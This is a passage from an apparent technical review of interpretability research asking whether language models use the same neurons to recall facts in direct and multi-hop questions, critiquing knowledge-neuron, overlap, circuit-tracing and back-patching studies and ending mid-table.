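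### Naming the bridge entity

The higher scores with a chain of thought do not show that weaker recall is the right explanation, because the written steps also change the text that the model is reading. In one of the worked examples in the prompt, the question asks who chairs the institution where Harvey Mansfield studied, and the steps name Harvard University before stating who chairs it. A model that follows this pattern for the Holden Caprice writes "General Motors" before it reaches the second fact. From then on, its task closely resembles answering the direct question on which Wang and colleagues found the neurons, so the neurons for the second fact should become more active whichever explanation is right.

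The zero-shot results fit this account fairly well. Wang and colleagues note that the instruction to think step by step, on its own, helped recall of the first fact more than recall of the second. They suggest that without examples, the models have trouble selecting which fact about the bridge entity to retrieve next.

A further experiment placed a false statement before the two-hop query. For "Where did the author of Middlemarch pass away?", the false statement was either "The author of Middlemarch is Jean Genet" or "George Eliot died in the city of Atlanta". The KN Score of the fact that each statement contradicted was higher than with an unrelated statement, and the statement about George Eliot also raised the score of the first fact, that George Eliot wrote Middlemarch. Wang and colleagues think that models become more confident in their own knowledge when a text contradicts it. A simpler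 explanation is that each false statement repeats the subject and relation of the true fact, and the one about George Eliot also names the bridge entity, which the query leaves out. Neurons that respond to "George Eliot" and "died" would be more active whether the model was about to answer "London" or "Atlanta".

### Correct answers classed as shortcuts

Wang and colleagues also use the KN Score to judge how a model arrived at a correct answer. They count a fact as recalled if its score on the two-hop query is above a threshold based on the scores for direct questions. They don't give the threshold's value. They class the answer as two-hop reasoning if both facts are recalled, and as a shortcut otherwise.

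| Model | Shortcuts, no chain of thought | Shortcuts, zero-shot | Shortcuts, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39% | 36% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 4% | 2% |

In most of the supposed shortcuts, only the first fact fell below the threshold. Wang and colleagues think the model skipped the manufacturer and used the fact about the chairperson directly. It was rare for both facts to fall below the threshold.

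If a model can recall a fact through other neurons, some of these correct answers are not shortcuts but ordinary two-hop reasoning that the chosen neurons do not register. The classification cannot separate the two, because it relies entirely on the invariance assumption. Real shortcuts surely exist, and a dataset of very popular entities may contain many, since the first and last entities of a chain probably often appear together in the training text. But the 44% figure for Mistral measures how often a score was low, and the share of real shortcuts could be much smaller.

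Random variation could produce figures of this size too. As an invented example, suppose a model always recalls both facts through the usual neurons. On two-hop queries, each fact's score averages 90% of its direct level, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the threshold is 80%. If the scores are normally distributed and independent, each falls below the threshold about 25% of the time, and at least one does so in 1 − 0.75² = 44% of cases, even though the model never takes a shortcut. But these assumptions make low scores equally common for both facts, so they don't explain why the first fact's score was low so much more often.

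The shared answer may explain that imbalance. The direct question about the second fact and the two-hop query both have the answer "Mary Barra", so neurons that help the model produce that name will be active in both. The neurons for the first fact don't get this extra activity, because they came from questions with the answer "General Motors". Among correct answers, the second fact should therefore appear to be recalled more often than the first, even if the model used both facts every time. The average scores in the earlier table show no consistent gap of this kind, but they include the many queries on which the model was not about to say "Mary Barra".

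### Switching the neurons off and turning them up

Activity alone does not show whether a model's answer depends on the neurons, so Wang and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations. For two-hop queries that a model had answered correctly, they set the activations of the neurons for one or both facts to zero and counted how many answers became wrong. For queries that the model had answered wrongly, they multiplied the activations by an unreported factor greater than 1 and counted how many answers became right. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen neurons, using as many as the two facts' sets contained together. All of these counts are for answers without a chain of thought.

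| Neurons changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answers broken by zeroing* | | | |
| first fact | 32% | 38% | 38% |
| second fact | 47% | 51% | 53% |
| both facts | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| random | 9% | 26% | 4% |
| *Wrong answers repaired by amplifying* | | | |
| first fact | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| second fact | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| both facts | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| random | 3% | 18% | 1% |

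In every model, zeroing both sets did far more damage than zeroing random neurons. So at least some of the neurons found with direct questions affect the two-hop answer, which the KN Score alone could not show.

The random control matters because the experiment separates queries by whether the model originally answered them correctly. Any disturbance can therefore only lower accuracy on the correct group and raise it on the wrong group. Llama 2 seems especially easy to disturb. Zeroing about 50 random neurons, out of several hundred thousand, made a quarter of its correct answers wrong, and amplifying random neurons corrected 18% of its wrong ones. Amplifying its neurons for the first fact corrected 20%, only two percentage points more than the random control.

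The control is also lenient. Most neurons are probably much less active than the selected ones at any given moment, so zeroing or multiplying them changes less. Active neurons from an unrelated fact would be a stricter control. Wang and colleagues do not report how the suppression affected ordinary text or unrelated questions. When Chen and colleagues zeroed the neurons of all wordings of a fact in Llama 3 8B, the model became much worse at both, so the suppression may have damaged two-hop answers partly by making the model worse in general.

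The effects are large for this method. Niu and colleagues found that zeroing the neurons they had located for grammar in BERT reversed at most 5.2% of its choices between a right and a wrong word. In the Llama models, Chen and colleagues disrupted about a third of direct answers by erasing the neurons found for the same wording. Wang and colleagues removed more neurons and tested questions that the models already answered unreliably. An answer that scores only slightly higher than its rival is easy to overturn, so part of the 64% to 92% may reflect how fragile two-hop answers are. Wang and colleagues give no figures for the same intervention on direct questions, which would show whether the model needs these neurons about equally in both cases.

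With worked examples in the prompt, zeroing both sets of neurons broke fewer of the correct answers: 50% in Mistral, 32% in Llama 2 and 66% in Llama 3. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that a researcher has disabled. They make the same claim for the bare instruction to think step by step, but in Llama 2 the share of broken answers rose from 64% to 72% with that instruction, which contradicts the claim. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the invariance assumption, because if other components can supply a fact when its usual neurons are zeroed, they may also supply part of it when those neurons are only less active.

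### How far the percentages agree

For each intervention, Wang and colleagues report the share of answers that changed and the resulting change in accuracy. Mistral answered 64.09% of the queries correctly, and zeroing both sets of neurons made 77.29% of those answers wrong, so accuracy should fall by 0.7729 × 64.09 = 49.5 percentage points, which matches the reported fall of 49.53.

The other results for zeroing both sets, and all three for zeroing random neurons, agree to within 0.7 points. When only one fact's neurons are zeroed, the gaps reach 2.6 points. The paper gives 38.07% for the first fact in both Llama models, but the drop in Llama 3's accuracy implies 35.5%, so one of these entries could be a copying error. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings on zeroing.

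The figures for amplifying the neurons are inconsistent. Mistral answered 35.91% of the queries wrongly, so correcting 31.05% of those answers should raise accuracy by 11.15 points.

| Neurons amplified | Reported share repaired | Gain in accuracy this implies | Reported gain in accuracy | Share repaired that the reported gain implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, both facts | 31% | 11.15 | 15.11 | 42% |
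| Llama 2 7B, both facts | 35% | 18.37 | 15.30 | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B, both facts | 38% | 11.78 | 8.02 | 26% |
| Mistral 7B, random | 3% | 0.98 | 4.57 | 13% |

Spoiled correct answers could explain why the Llama models gained less accuracy than expected, but not why Mistral gained more. According to the paper, the neurons were also amplified only for questions the model had answered wrongly. Whichever column is right, amplifying both sets had a larger effect than amplifying random neurons. But the ranking of the models depends on the column, since Mistral has the lowest share of repaired answers in one and the highest in the other.

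This matters for one of the paper's main claims, that more than a third of reasoning errors come from failures to retrieve a fact. The reported shares average 35%, but Mistral's is below a third, and the shares implied by the gains in accuracy are below a third for both Llama models. Subtracting the answers that random neurons also corrected from the reported shares leaves 28% for Mistral, 17% for Llama 2 and 37% for Llama 3.

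Correcting an answer also doesn't show why it was wrong. Suppose the invented model wrongly links the Holden Caprice to Ford and gives "Bill Ford" 3 points. Neurons A and B are weakly active, with activations that add up to 1, so "Mary Barra" gets 2 points and loses. Doubling both activations gives "Mary Barra" 4 points and corrects the answer, but the model's error was in the first fact, the car's manufacturer, which is still wrong.

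### When both questions have the same answer

This example depends on neurons that promote a name directly, and the search is likely to select such neurons. Dai and colleagues score neurons only by their effect on the correct answer, so a neuron that promotes the names of well-known executives can score highly on every wording of the direct question without responding to General Motors.

The test of the second fact is therefore confounded, because Wang and colleagues found its neurons on questions with the answer "Mary Barra" and then tested them on a two-hop query with the same answer. Zeroing neurons that promote the name would break both answers, even if the model looked up the chairperson in different places. This is more plausible because Wang and colleagues found the neurons mostly in the uppermost layers. Niu and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT for both facts and grammar.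 Little computation follows these layers, so neurons there mostly affect the choice of the next word. The second fact produced the largest effects of any single set in the table of interventions, but those effects are weak evidence that the same neurons carry the fact itself in both questions.

The first fact provides cleaner evidence. Its neurons come from questions with the answer "General Motors", and promoting that name at the end of the Holden question would, if anything, favour a wrong answer. Yet zeroing these neurons broke 32% of correct answers in Mistral and 38% in each Llama model. Zeroing about twice as many random neurons broke 9% in Mistral, 26% in Llama 2 and 4% in Llama 3, so the gap is modest in Llama 2 and clear in the other two models.

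Query neurons may explain this effect. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes "value neurons", which contain information about the predicted word, from "query neurons", which help activate value neurons and need not contain that information themselves. A query neuron does this by writing a vector that matches the key of a later value neuron. *ACE* (2025) applies the distinction to multi-hop questions in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, and describes query neurons for the unnamed subject that activate value neurons further along the chain. A neuron that promotes "General Motors" in a direct question could work as a query neuron in the Holden question and help activate the neurons for "Mary Barra", provided it sits early enough for later layers to use its output.

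But the invariance assumption is also easier to accept for the first fact. "Which company manufactures the Holden Caprice?" and "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" both name the car and refer to its manufacturer, so we should expect some shared neurons. The assumption is most doubtful for the second fact, whose subject appears in the direct question but not in the two-hop query. The interventions therefore give their best evidence for the fact where the assumption was already more plausible. They leave the second fact unresolved because its direct question has the same answer as the two-hop query.

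### The check with "Paris"

The small check in Wang and colleagues' appendix is relevant to this confound because all of its sentences lead the model to "Paris". The table gives the full KN Scores for the 26 neurons of (France, capital, Paris).

| Sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| two wordings of the fact | 1.98 and 2.01 | 2.25 and 2.27 | 2.04 and 2.06 |
| six other sentences, lowest | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
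| six other sentences, highest | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

The six other sentences score lower in every model, but they keep between 55% and 83% of the score. Some of that activity may come from the shared answer, and some from neurons that are active on almost any text. A sentence with a different answer would help separate these, but the check contains none. The selection effect described above also favours the two wordings, because they closely resemble the questions used to find the neurons. One of the six sentences, about the football club Paris Saint-Germain, contains the answer.

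The check is more useful for judging the two-hop results. On average, the six sentences score 38% below the two wordings in Llama 2, 30% below in Llama 3 and 23% below in Mistral. The second fact's scores on two-hop queries fell by only 8%, 9% and 12%. If Paris is a typical case, the neurons for the second fact are more active on two-hop queries than the shared answer would explain, which supports the invariance assumption. However, one fact is weak evidence for this, and a two-hop query shares more than the answer with its direct question. "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" contains the word "chairperson", as the direct question does, whereas a sentence about the Louvre need not contain the word "capital". Neurons that respond to the relation, whatever the company, would keep the score high without carrying the fact that Mary Barra chairs General Motors.

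## Direct comparisons of the neurons used in one-step and multi-step questions

One way to check the invariance assumption is to search for neurons on both the direct questions and the multi-hop question and compare the two sets. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, did this for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 trace neurons on multi-hop questions in more detail but do not repeat the comparison. Sakarvadia (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, also compared single-hop and multi-hop prompts, but she looked at attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) in GPT-2 models rather than neurons.

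### The overlap measure

Ju and colleagues used a dataset with 1,000 questions each of two, three and four hops. One of them is "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?", which in this dataset leads from Twitter to Jack Dorsey and from him to the United States. For each item, they ran Dai and colleagues' attribution method on the multi-hop question and on every single-hop question it depends on. They kept the neurons with a score above 0.2 and computed the overlap

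$$O=\frac{|N_{\text{single}}\cap N_{\text{multi}}|}{|N_{\text{single}}|}$$

Here $N_{\text{multi}}$ is the set of neurons for the multi-hop question and $N_{\text{single}}$ is the combined set for its single-hop questions. They interpret a low overlap as a sign that the model took a shortcut.

The paper defines $N_{\text{single}}$ as the intersection of the sets for the single-hop questions, but its counts suggest a union. It reports that the single-hop sets are about ten times as large as the multi-hop sets, and explains that each single-hop set comes from two to four questions. That explanation fits only a union, because adding questions can't enlarge an intersection.

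The table gives the overlap at three thresholds. The paper gives no unit for these numbers, but they must be percentages, since a share cannot exceed 1. The starting subject and final answer of a "rare" pair occur together at most 10 times in Wikipedia paragraphs, while those of a "frequent" pair occur together more often.

| Prompt | Subject and answer together | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 |
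|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediate answer | rare | 3.09% | 3.41% | 7.67% |
| immediate answer | frequent | 2.40% | 2.89% | 6.76% |
| chain of thought | rare | 3.01% | 3.61% | 8.08% |
| chain of thought | frequent | 2.73% | 3.46% | 7.82% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that models take more shortcuts when the subject and answer often occur together, and fewer when they write out their steps. The overlap between the neurons used in one-step and multi-step questions is 0.15 to 0.91 percentage points lower for frequent pairs than for rare ones in all six comparisons. Chain of thought raises the overlap in five of six comparisons and lowers it slightly for rare pairs at the lowest threshold. Ju and colleagues give no margins of error for these small differences, and the figures for thresholds 0.1 and 0.3 come from a random sample of 500 items.

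### Why a low overlap is hard to interpret

This measure of overlap could not have gone much higher than 3%, because the multi-hop question selects far fewer neurons than the direct questions, so a low value does not imply almost complete separation. Suppose the direct questions about the Holden Caprice's manufacturer and General Motors' chairperson select 50 neurons each, with none in common, and the two-hop question selects 10. If 4 of those 10 are also in the direct sets, the overlap is 4/100, or 4%. If all 10 are, the overlap is 10%. Given the tenfold difference in size that Ju and colleagues report, an overlap of 3.41% would mean that roughly a third of the neurons for the multi-hop question also appear for the direct questions.

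The difference in size is also puzzling. Pooling two to four questions can make a set at most two to four times as large, so each direct question must also select at least 2.5 times as many neurons as the multi-hop question. The reason may be the threshold, since Dai and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score, but the formula in Ju and colleagues' paper uses a fixed score of 0.2. Under the original attribution formula, a score measures a drop in the probability of the answer, so it cannot exceed that probability. If GPT-J gives the right answer a probability of 0.15 on a multi-hop question, no neuron can reach the fixed threshold, and the overlap is zero whichever neurons the model uses. Ju and colleagues do not describe limiting the comparison to questions GPT-J answers correctly. If their code uses the relative threshold, this problem does not arise, but the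 difference in size needs another explanation.

The comparison also lacks two baselines. The first is the overlap between two wordings of the same direct question. Chen and colleagues found that rewording alone can change most of the neurons selected for a fact, and Ju and colleagues used only one wording of each question, so their sets include neurons specific to that wording. If rewording a direct question lowers the overlap as much as switching to a multi-hop question does, the low figures are not evidence that reasoning uses different neurons. The second baseline is the overlap between the Holden question and a question such as "Who chairs Toyota?", which is needed to discount shared neurons that do not carry the fact about General Motors.

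The overlap expected by chance is too low to replace these baselines. GPT-J has about 459,000 neurons, so ten neurons drawn at random would include, on average, 0.002% of any direct set. Almost any two questions in the same format would share more neurons than that.

Shortcuts, which Ju and colleagues offer as the explanation for the low overlap, can account for only a small part of it. If they were the main cause, the overlap should be much higher for pairs that offer little opportunity for a shortcut. For example, the musician Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump never occur together in a Wikipedia paragraph, so a model asked for the head of state of Rivers's country has to work it out. Yet at the main threshold the overlap is 3.41% for rare pairs and 2.89% for frequent ones, about half a percentage point apart. Even that difference may have another cause, because frequent pairs often have very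 common answers such as "English" or "United States of America". The paper also doesn't separate the results by number of hops, although each extra hop adds neurons to the overlap's denominator.

The chain-of-thought figures raise a different doubt, because Ju and colleagues searched for neurons after the model had written its steps. In their worked examples, the last step already contains the answer, so a model can copy it without recalling anything. One example states that Joe Biden's spouse is Jill Biden and then gives "Jill Biden" as the answer. If the overlap mainly reflected the recall of facts, it should fall when copying replaces recall, but it rises slightly at the main threshold. The shared neurons may therefore have more to do with producing a particular name than with retrieving a fact.

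The overlap is more than twice as high at the highest threshold, 0.3, as at 0.2, which could fit this explanation. Only the most influential neurons pass a threshold of 0.3, and they may be shared more often because they support many different answers. But the overlap would also increase if the direct sets shrank faster than the multi-hop sets, which is close to Ju and colleagues' explanation.

### Tracing a two-hop question

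*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* examines which neurons Llama 3.1 8B Instruct uses on a two-hop question and what each group of them does. It uses a method called RelP, which leaves the model's ordinary computation unchanged but simplifies the calculation of slopes. For that calculation, RelP treats the attention weights, the scaling of vectors between layers and the nonlinear part of each neuron as constants. A single backward pass then gives every neuron a score:

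$$\text{RelP}_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

In this case study, *m* is the sum of the scores of the five most likely next tokens. RelP seems to locate influential neurons more reliably than integrated gradients, which the knowledge neuron search uses. On a grammar benchmark, about 200 neurons chosen with RelP reproduced the model's behaviour almost completely while all the others were held at their average activation, whereas it took more neurons with integrated gradients. Some of the low overlap in GPT-J could therefore come from errors in the knowledge neuron search.

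For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the search returned 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of *m*. The researchers excluded 12 neurons that had appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions in the text. A comparison of direct and multi-hop questions should exclude such neurons too. A language model had written a description of each neuron from examples of text that activates it. From the 257, the researchers hand-picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

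| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| "state" | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| "Texas" | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| "say a capital" | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| "say Austin" | 3 | 30 and 31 |

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's most likely answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. The question never mentions Texas, so this is good evidence that the model identifies the bridge entity internally and uses it to reach the answer. They also varied one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal activation on all 50 questions. For most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

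The case study includes no direct questions, so it does not show whether these groups also matter for "What is the capital of Texas?". Some of them probably do, because the description of the layer 23 neuron mentions the word "is" in phrases about state capitals, and a direct question naturally leads to such a phrase. But this neuron favours the capital over the state for most of the 50 questions so, like neuron D in the invented model, it can matter in both kinds of question without carrying any one fact.

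Even if all six groups were also active in the direct question, it would be unclear whether the same components carry the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas in both questions. The groups represent the entities, the relation and the answer, and none of them obviously carries the fact. The "say Austin" neurons might carry it if they respond to the combination of "Texas" and "capital", but one of them is described as "words ending in 'un'". The fact could also be carried by some of the other 234 neurons or by attention.

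### Neurons that activate other neurons

*ACE* suggests how a direct question and a two-hop question might share only some of their neurons. It distinguishes value neurons, which promote an answer, from query neurons, which help activate later value neurons. In GPT-J, the activity of query neurons peaks one or two layers before that of value neurons. Ablating the 100 most important query neurons in layer 16 lowered performance on two-hop questions by 46.2%, and doing the same in layer 18 lowered it by 61.9%. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17. Value neurons elsewhere changed little, which suggests a specific connection between the ablated query neurons and the value neurons in those layers, although *ACE* gives no results for ablating 100 other neurons in the same layers as the query neurons.

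If two-hop recall works this way, the same value neurons might promote "Mary Barra" in both questions, while the neurons that activate them differ. The name General Motors could activate them in the direct question, and query neurons for the unnamed company could do so in the Holden question. A search on the direct question would then find the value neurons but miss some of the query neurons that the two-hop answer depends on.

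The researchers ran their search on both single-hop and multi-hop questions, so they could have tested whether the same neurons are used in both. But they don't report the overlap between individual neurons, and for single-hop questions they report only which layers matter most.

*ACE* also reports an ablation of 27 neurons in Qwen3-8B, using the direct question "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". Accuracy over 1,000 samples was 3.2% without these neurons and 59.4% without 27 others that had high importance scores. The low accuracy is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the 27 neurons for promoting words that include the correct answer. The paper presents the result as evidence of the coordination that multi-hop reasoning needs, but it provides no evidence about whether a two-hop question needs the same neurons.

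### The same neurons across languages

A translation changes a question more than a paraphrase does. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap* (2026), investigated why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can answer a multi-hop question in English but fail on its translation. They used attribution patching, a fast estimate of what would happen if one replaced a neuron's activation in a failed run with its activation in a successful run:

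$$A_i\approx\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\,\bigl(a_i^{\text{success}}-a_i^{\text{failure}}\bigr)$$

*M* measures how far the replacement restores the correct answer. A neuron that is equally active in both runs scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it. The method is therefore suited to explaining why the model fails, but it can miss neurons that carry a fact in both runs.

On 100 questions, Sun and colleagues found a large core of neurons that several languages share. One neuron in layer 21 responds to the United States, and one in layer 24 responds to text just before the word "Washington". Zeroing 50 of the neurons they found reduced accuracy to almost zero, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect.

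In their main example, they ask the model for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answers "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. An attention head that attends to the "America" neurons in the English run attends to "Canada" neurons in the Italian run. When they strengthened the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" neurons, the Italian answer became "Washington". They conclude that the model has the facts but attention fails to bring the right information to the neurons that hold them.

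The intervention supports only part of that conclusion. Because it supplies the bridge entity, it shows that the model can get from America to Washington in an Italian question, but not that the model can work out from the question that Faris is American. Attention to the wrong country also cannot fully explain the error, because the capital of Canada is Ottawa, not Toronto. Retraining the 40 most important attention heads on 2,000 Japanese examples raised average accuracy across eight languages from 15.3% to 18.6%. Accuracy also improved in languages outside the training data, which suggests that these heads contribute to the failures, but most failures remained.

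A routing failure would also affect the KN Score, because if attention does not bring the right information to a position, the fact's neurons there stay inactive even though the fact is intact in the weights. Wang and colleagues would then be right that recall had failed, and the fix would have to be made in attention. Sun and colleagues' results also show that many important neurons can stay the same when the wording changes a lot, which gives the invariance assumption some support. But all their questions are multi-hop, so the model still has to identify the bridge entity itself in every language.

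### The results for each meaning of "the same neurons"

Ju and colleagues' overlap in GPT-J is the only direct measurement of whether a search selects the same neurons for one-step and multi-step questions. The sets are far from identical, but without the two baselines, the measurement cannot show whether the reasoning step causes the difference.

The closest evidence for similar activation comes from two prompts in *ACE*. One is the direct question about Tim Duncan, and the other adds "originates from" to the same words to ask which country his sport comes from. In both, the word "plays" already brings up "basketball" strongly. But this is not independent evidence of invariance, because identical opening words must produce identical activations in the same model. An informative test would compare the end of the longer prompt, where the model needs a fact about basketball, with a direct question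 about where basketball comes from. *ACE* does not make this comparison.

The evidence that particular neurons are needed for an answer is much stronger, but none of the researchers removed the same neurons during both direct and two-hop questions. Steering the "Texas" neurons and ablating query neurons changed two-hop answers, while removing the 27 basketball neurons disrupted a direct answer. Wang and colleagues came closer by finding neurons with direct questions and zeroing them during two-hop queries. Their result for the second fact is ambiguous, though, because the direct question about that fact has the same answer as the two-hop query.

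The relevant evidence on shared storage comes from editing, in which researchers rewrite weights to change a fact. *ACE* uses multi-hop questions to choose which layers to edit, then tests whether multi-hop answers reflect the new facts. The answers reflected them 46.5% of the time in GPT-J and 58.2% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 37.0% and 20.8% for an earlier method called PMET, gains of 9.4 and 37.5 percentage points. The gains over AlphaEdit, a stronger method than PMET, are about 7 and 13 points. Editing more layers does not explain the advantage over PMET, which reached only 38.3% and 21.1% when it edited as many layers as *ACE* did.

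These gains are consistent with multi-hop answers depending partly on weights that direct questions do not reveal, but it is unclear which weights those are. In its analysis, *ACE* places GPT-J's query layers at 16 to 18 and its value layers at 28 to 30, although the model has only 28 layers. The experimental settings instead list layers 3 to 8 and 26 to 28. If the settings are correct, the researchers edited different query layers from those whose ablation disrupted two-hop answers.

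## Word order, network depth and the need for a second copy of a fact

A transformer's design alone answers part of the question. Later words cannot affect earlier positions, so some wordings guarantee that a two-hop question and a direct question use the same neurons for the first fact. The two questions sometimes cannot use the same neurons for the second fact, because later layers cannot affect earlier ones.

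### What the order of the words guarantees

*Back Attention* studies prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". This prompt is identical to the direct question "Mozart's mother is" up to the word "mother", so the model uses the same neurons in both prompts for anything it works out about Mozart's mother, Maria, while processing those shared words.

"The spouse of the mother of Mozart is" opens with words that the direct question "The mother of Mozart is" lacks. Attention can carry information from "the spouse of" to every later position, so the activations at "Mozart" are not guaranteed to match between the two prompts from the first layer on. The Holden question has the same word order, with "chairperson" before "the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice".

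The guarantee does not cover the second fact in either order, because the direct question about that fact, "Maria's spouse is", shares no opening words with a prompt about Mozart. Even for the first fact, the guarantee ends at the word "mother", so the activations can differ at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

The possessive order also delays the choice of answer, because the model reads "Mozart" before it reads "mother" or "father". *Back Attention* traced 889 direct questions in Llama 2 7B and found that lower layers first add general features of Mozart, including both "Maria" and "Leopold". Deeper layers then combine these features with "mother" at the relation word and the end of the prompt to select "Maria". The researchers, who also count units inside attention heads as neurons, place the knowledge behind the features in layers 7 to 20 and the knowledge behind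 the selection in layers 20 to 31.

The bridge entity therefore emerges near the top of the network, with few layers left for the second fact. On 568 questions in which all three entities were people, Llama 2 7B chose the right answer 52.3% of the time. It gave the bridge entity ("Maria" in the example) 42.4% of the time and the first person's own spouse or equivalent the other 5.3%. When the model wrongly gave the bridge entity, attention drew heavily on the position of "mother" at about layer 28. This left only layers 28 to 31 to connect Maria with her spouse. They raised the probability of "Leopold", but the probability of "Maria" rose more. So using the same neurons for the first fact does not ensure a correct answer, and in these cases their output competes with it.

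### Why the second fact may need a later copy

A model can use the bridge entity only in layers above the one that identifies it. Suppose the neurons that supply "Mary Barra" in the direct question are in layer 10, and the model identifies General Motors in layer 15 when it reads the Holden question. That result cannot reach layer 10 at the same position or any later position in the question. Unless the model writes "General Motors" in a chain of thought, it can look up the chairperson only if weights above layer 15 also store the fact that Mary Barra chairs the company.

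This argument does not require two copies of every fact. If the neurons for "Mary Barra" are in layer 25 in the direct question, the model can use them for the Holden question too. In the paper that introduced the KN Score, the neurons identified were mostly in the uppermost layers, which leaves this possibility open.

Storing a fact only once becomes a problem when the fact also has to serve as a first step. To answer "Where was the chairperson of General Motors born?", the model must find Mary Barra early enough to look up her birthplace afterwards. In the Holden question, it must find her after it has identified General Motors. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if each fact had one randomly chosen location, the two facts a question needs would be in the right order only about half the time. To combine facts freely in a single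 pass, a model therefore needs to store many of them at more than one depth.

### When the two steps happen in pretrained models

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this sequence in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. One of their questions is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon. They dropped questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since these allow shortcuts.

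Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to find out what an internal state contains. It inserts the vector from one position and layer into a separate prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector contained information about him. The researchers read the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" and the answer at the last word of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions that the models answered correctly.

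| Model | Layers | Bridge entity readable | Answer readable | Wrong answers repaired by back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% or 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% or 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% or 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% or 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% or 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% or 62% |

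In every model, the bridge entity appears before the final answer on average, which must be true for the depth argument to hold. But Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 46% to 75% of these cases, so the averages leave out many questions. In all six models, feed-forward blocks promoted the final answer more often than attention did, on average in the upper two-fifths of the network.

With this word order, a 32-layer model represents the bridge entity by about layer 9. With "Mozart's mother's spouse is", *Back Attention* traces the bridge entity to layers above 20. The two results come from different methods, but the difference in depth could help explain why models do worse on possessive prompts. The wording also determines which layers are available for the second fact, so it may affect which neurons carry that fact.

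The last column comes from Biran and colleagues' back-patching experiment, which used questions that a model answered wrongly even though it had learned both facts. They recorded the state at one position in a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. The two percentages are for patching at the end of "Imagine" and at the last word. Biran and colleagues conclude that later layers sometimes lack knowledge that earlier layers have.

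These percentages are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a repair if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs and an 80-layer model more than 3,000. They don't report how often the same search would produce a particular wrong answer. A repair may also succeed either because the early layers contain the missing fact or because the model benefits from running its middle and upper layers a second time.

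*Back Attention* turns the idea into a trained component. After an ordinary pass, a low layer attends to higher-layer states at all positions, and the model runs again with this added information. The researchers added the component to layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained nothing else. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. In the Mozart example, the trained component brought information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" back to layer 6 at the end of the prompt.

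Some of this gain may come from training on two-hop questions, which the comparison models did not have. A smaller experiment on addition, with three networks trained from scratch, has a better control. A one-layer network reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer network 92.5%, and a one-layer network with back attention 93.8%. So access to higher-layer states can replace a second layer, at least in arithmetic.

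### Counting copies by how much a model can store

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, estimated the number of copies of a fact without searching for neurons. They used an earlier finding that a transformer can memorize about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. A model that has to store every fact twice should therefore need about twice as many parameters.

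They generated between 1,000 and 250,000 fictional people, each with 17 relations to randomly chosen others, such as "mother" and "boss", and four properties, such as a birth city. They then trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on direct questions and on two-hop questions about, for example, Bob's mother's boss. They considered three algorithms:

- A table of answers stores the answer to every two-hop question separately.
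- Two stored functions hold every fact twice. The model looks up Bob's mother in lower layers and her boss in higher layers.
- One reused function holds every fact once, and the model applies it twice. An ordinary transformer cannot do this within a single pass.

Picking one of *N* people takes log₂ *N* bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 people. With *R* relations, there are *NR* facts and *NR*² two-hop questions. The table leaves out the four properties and the roughly 39,000 bits that every algorithm needs for the people's names.

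| Algorithm | Bits needed | With 1,000 people and 17 relations | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| table of answers | *NR*² log₂ *N* | 2,880,000 | 1,440,000 |
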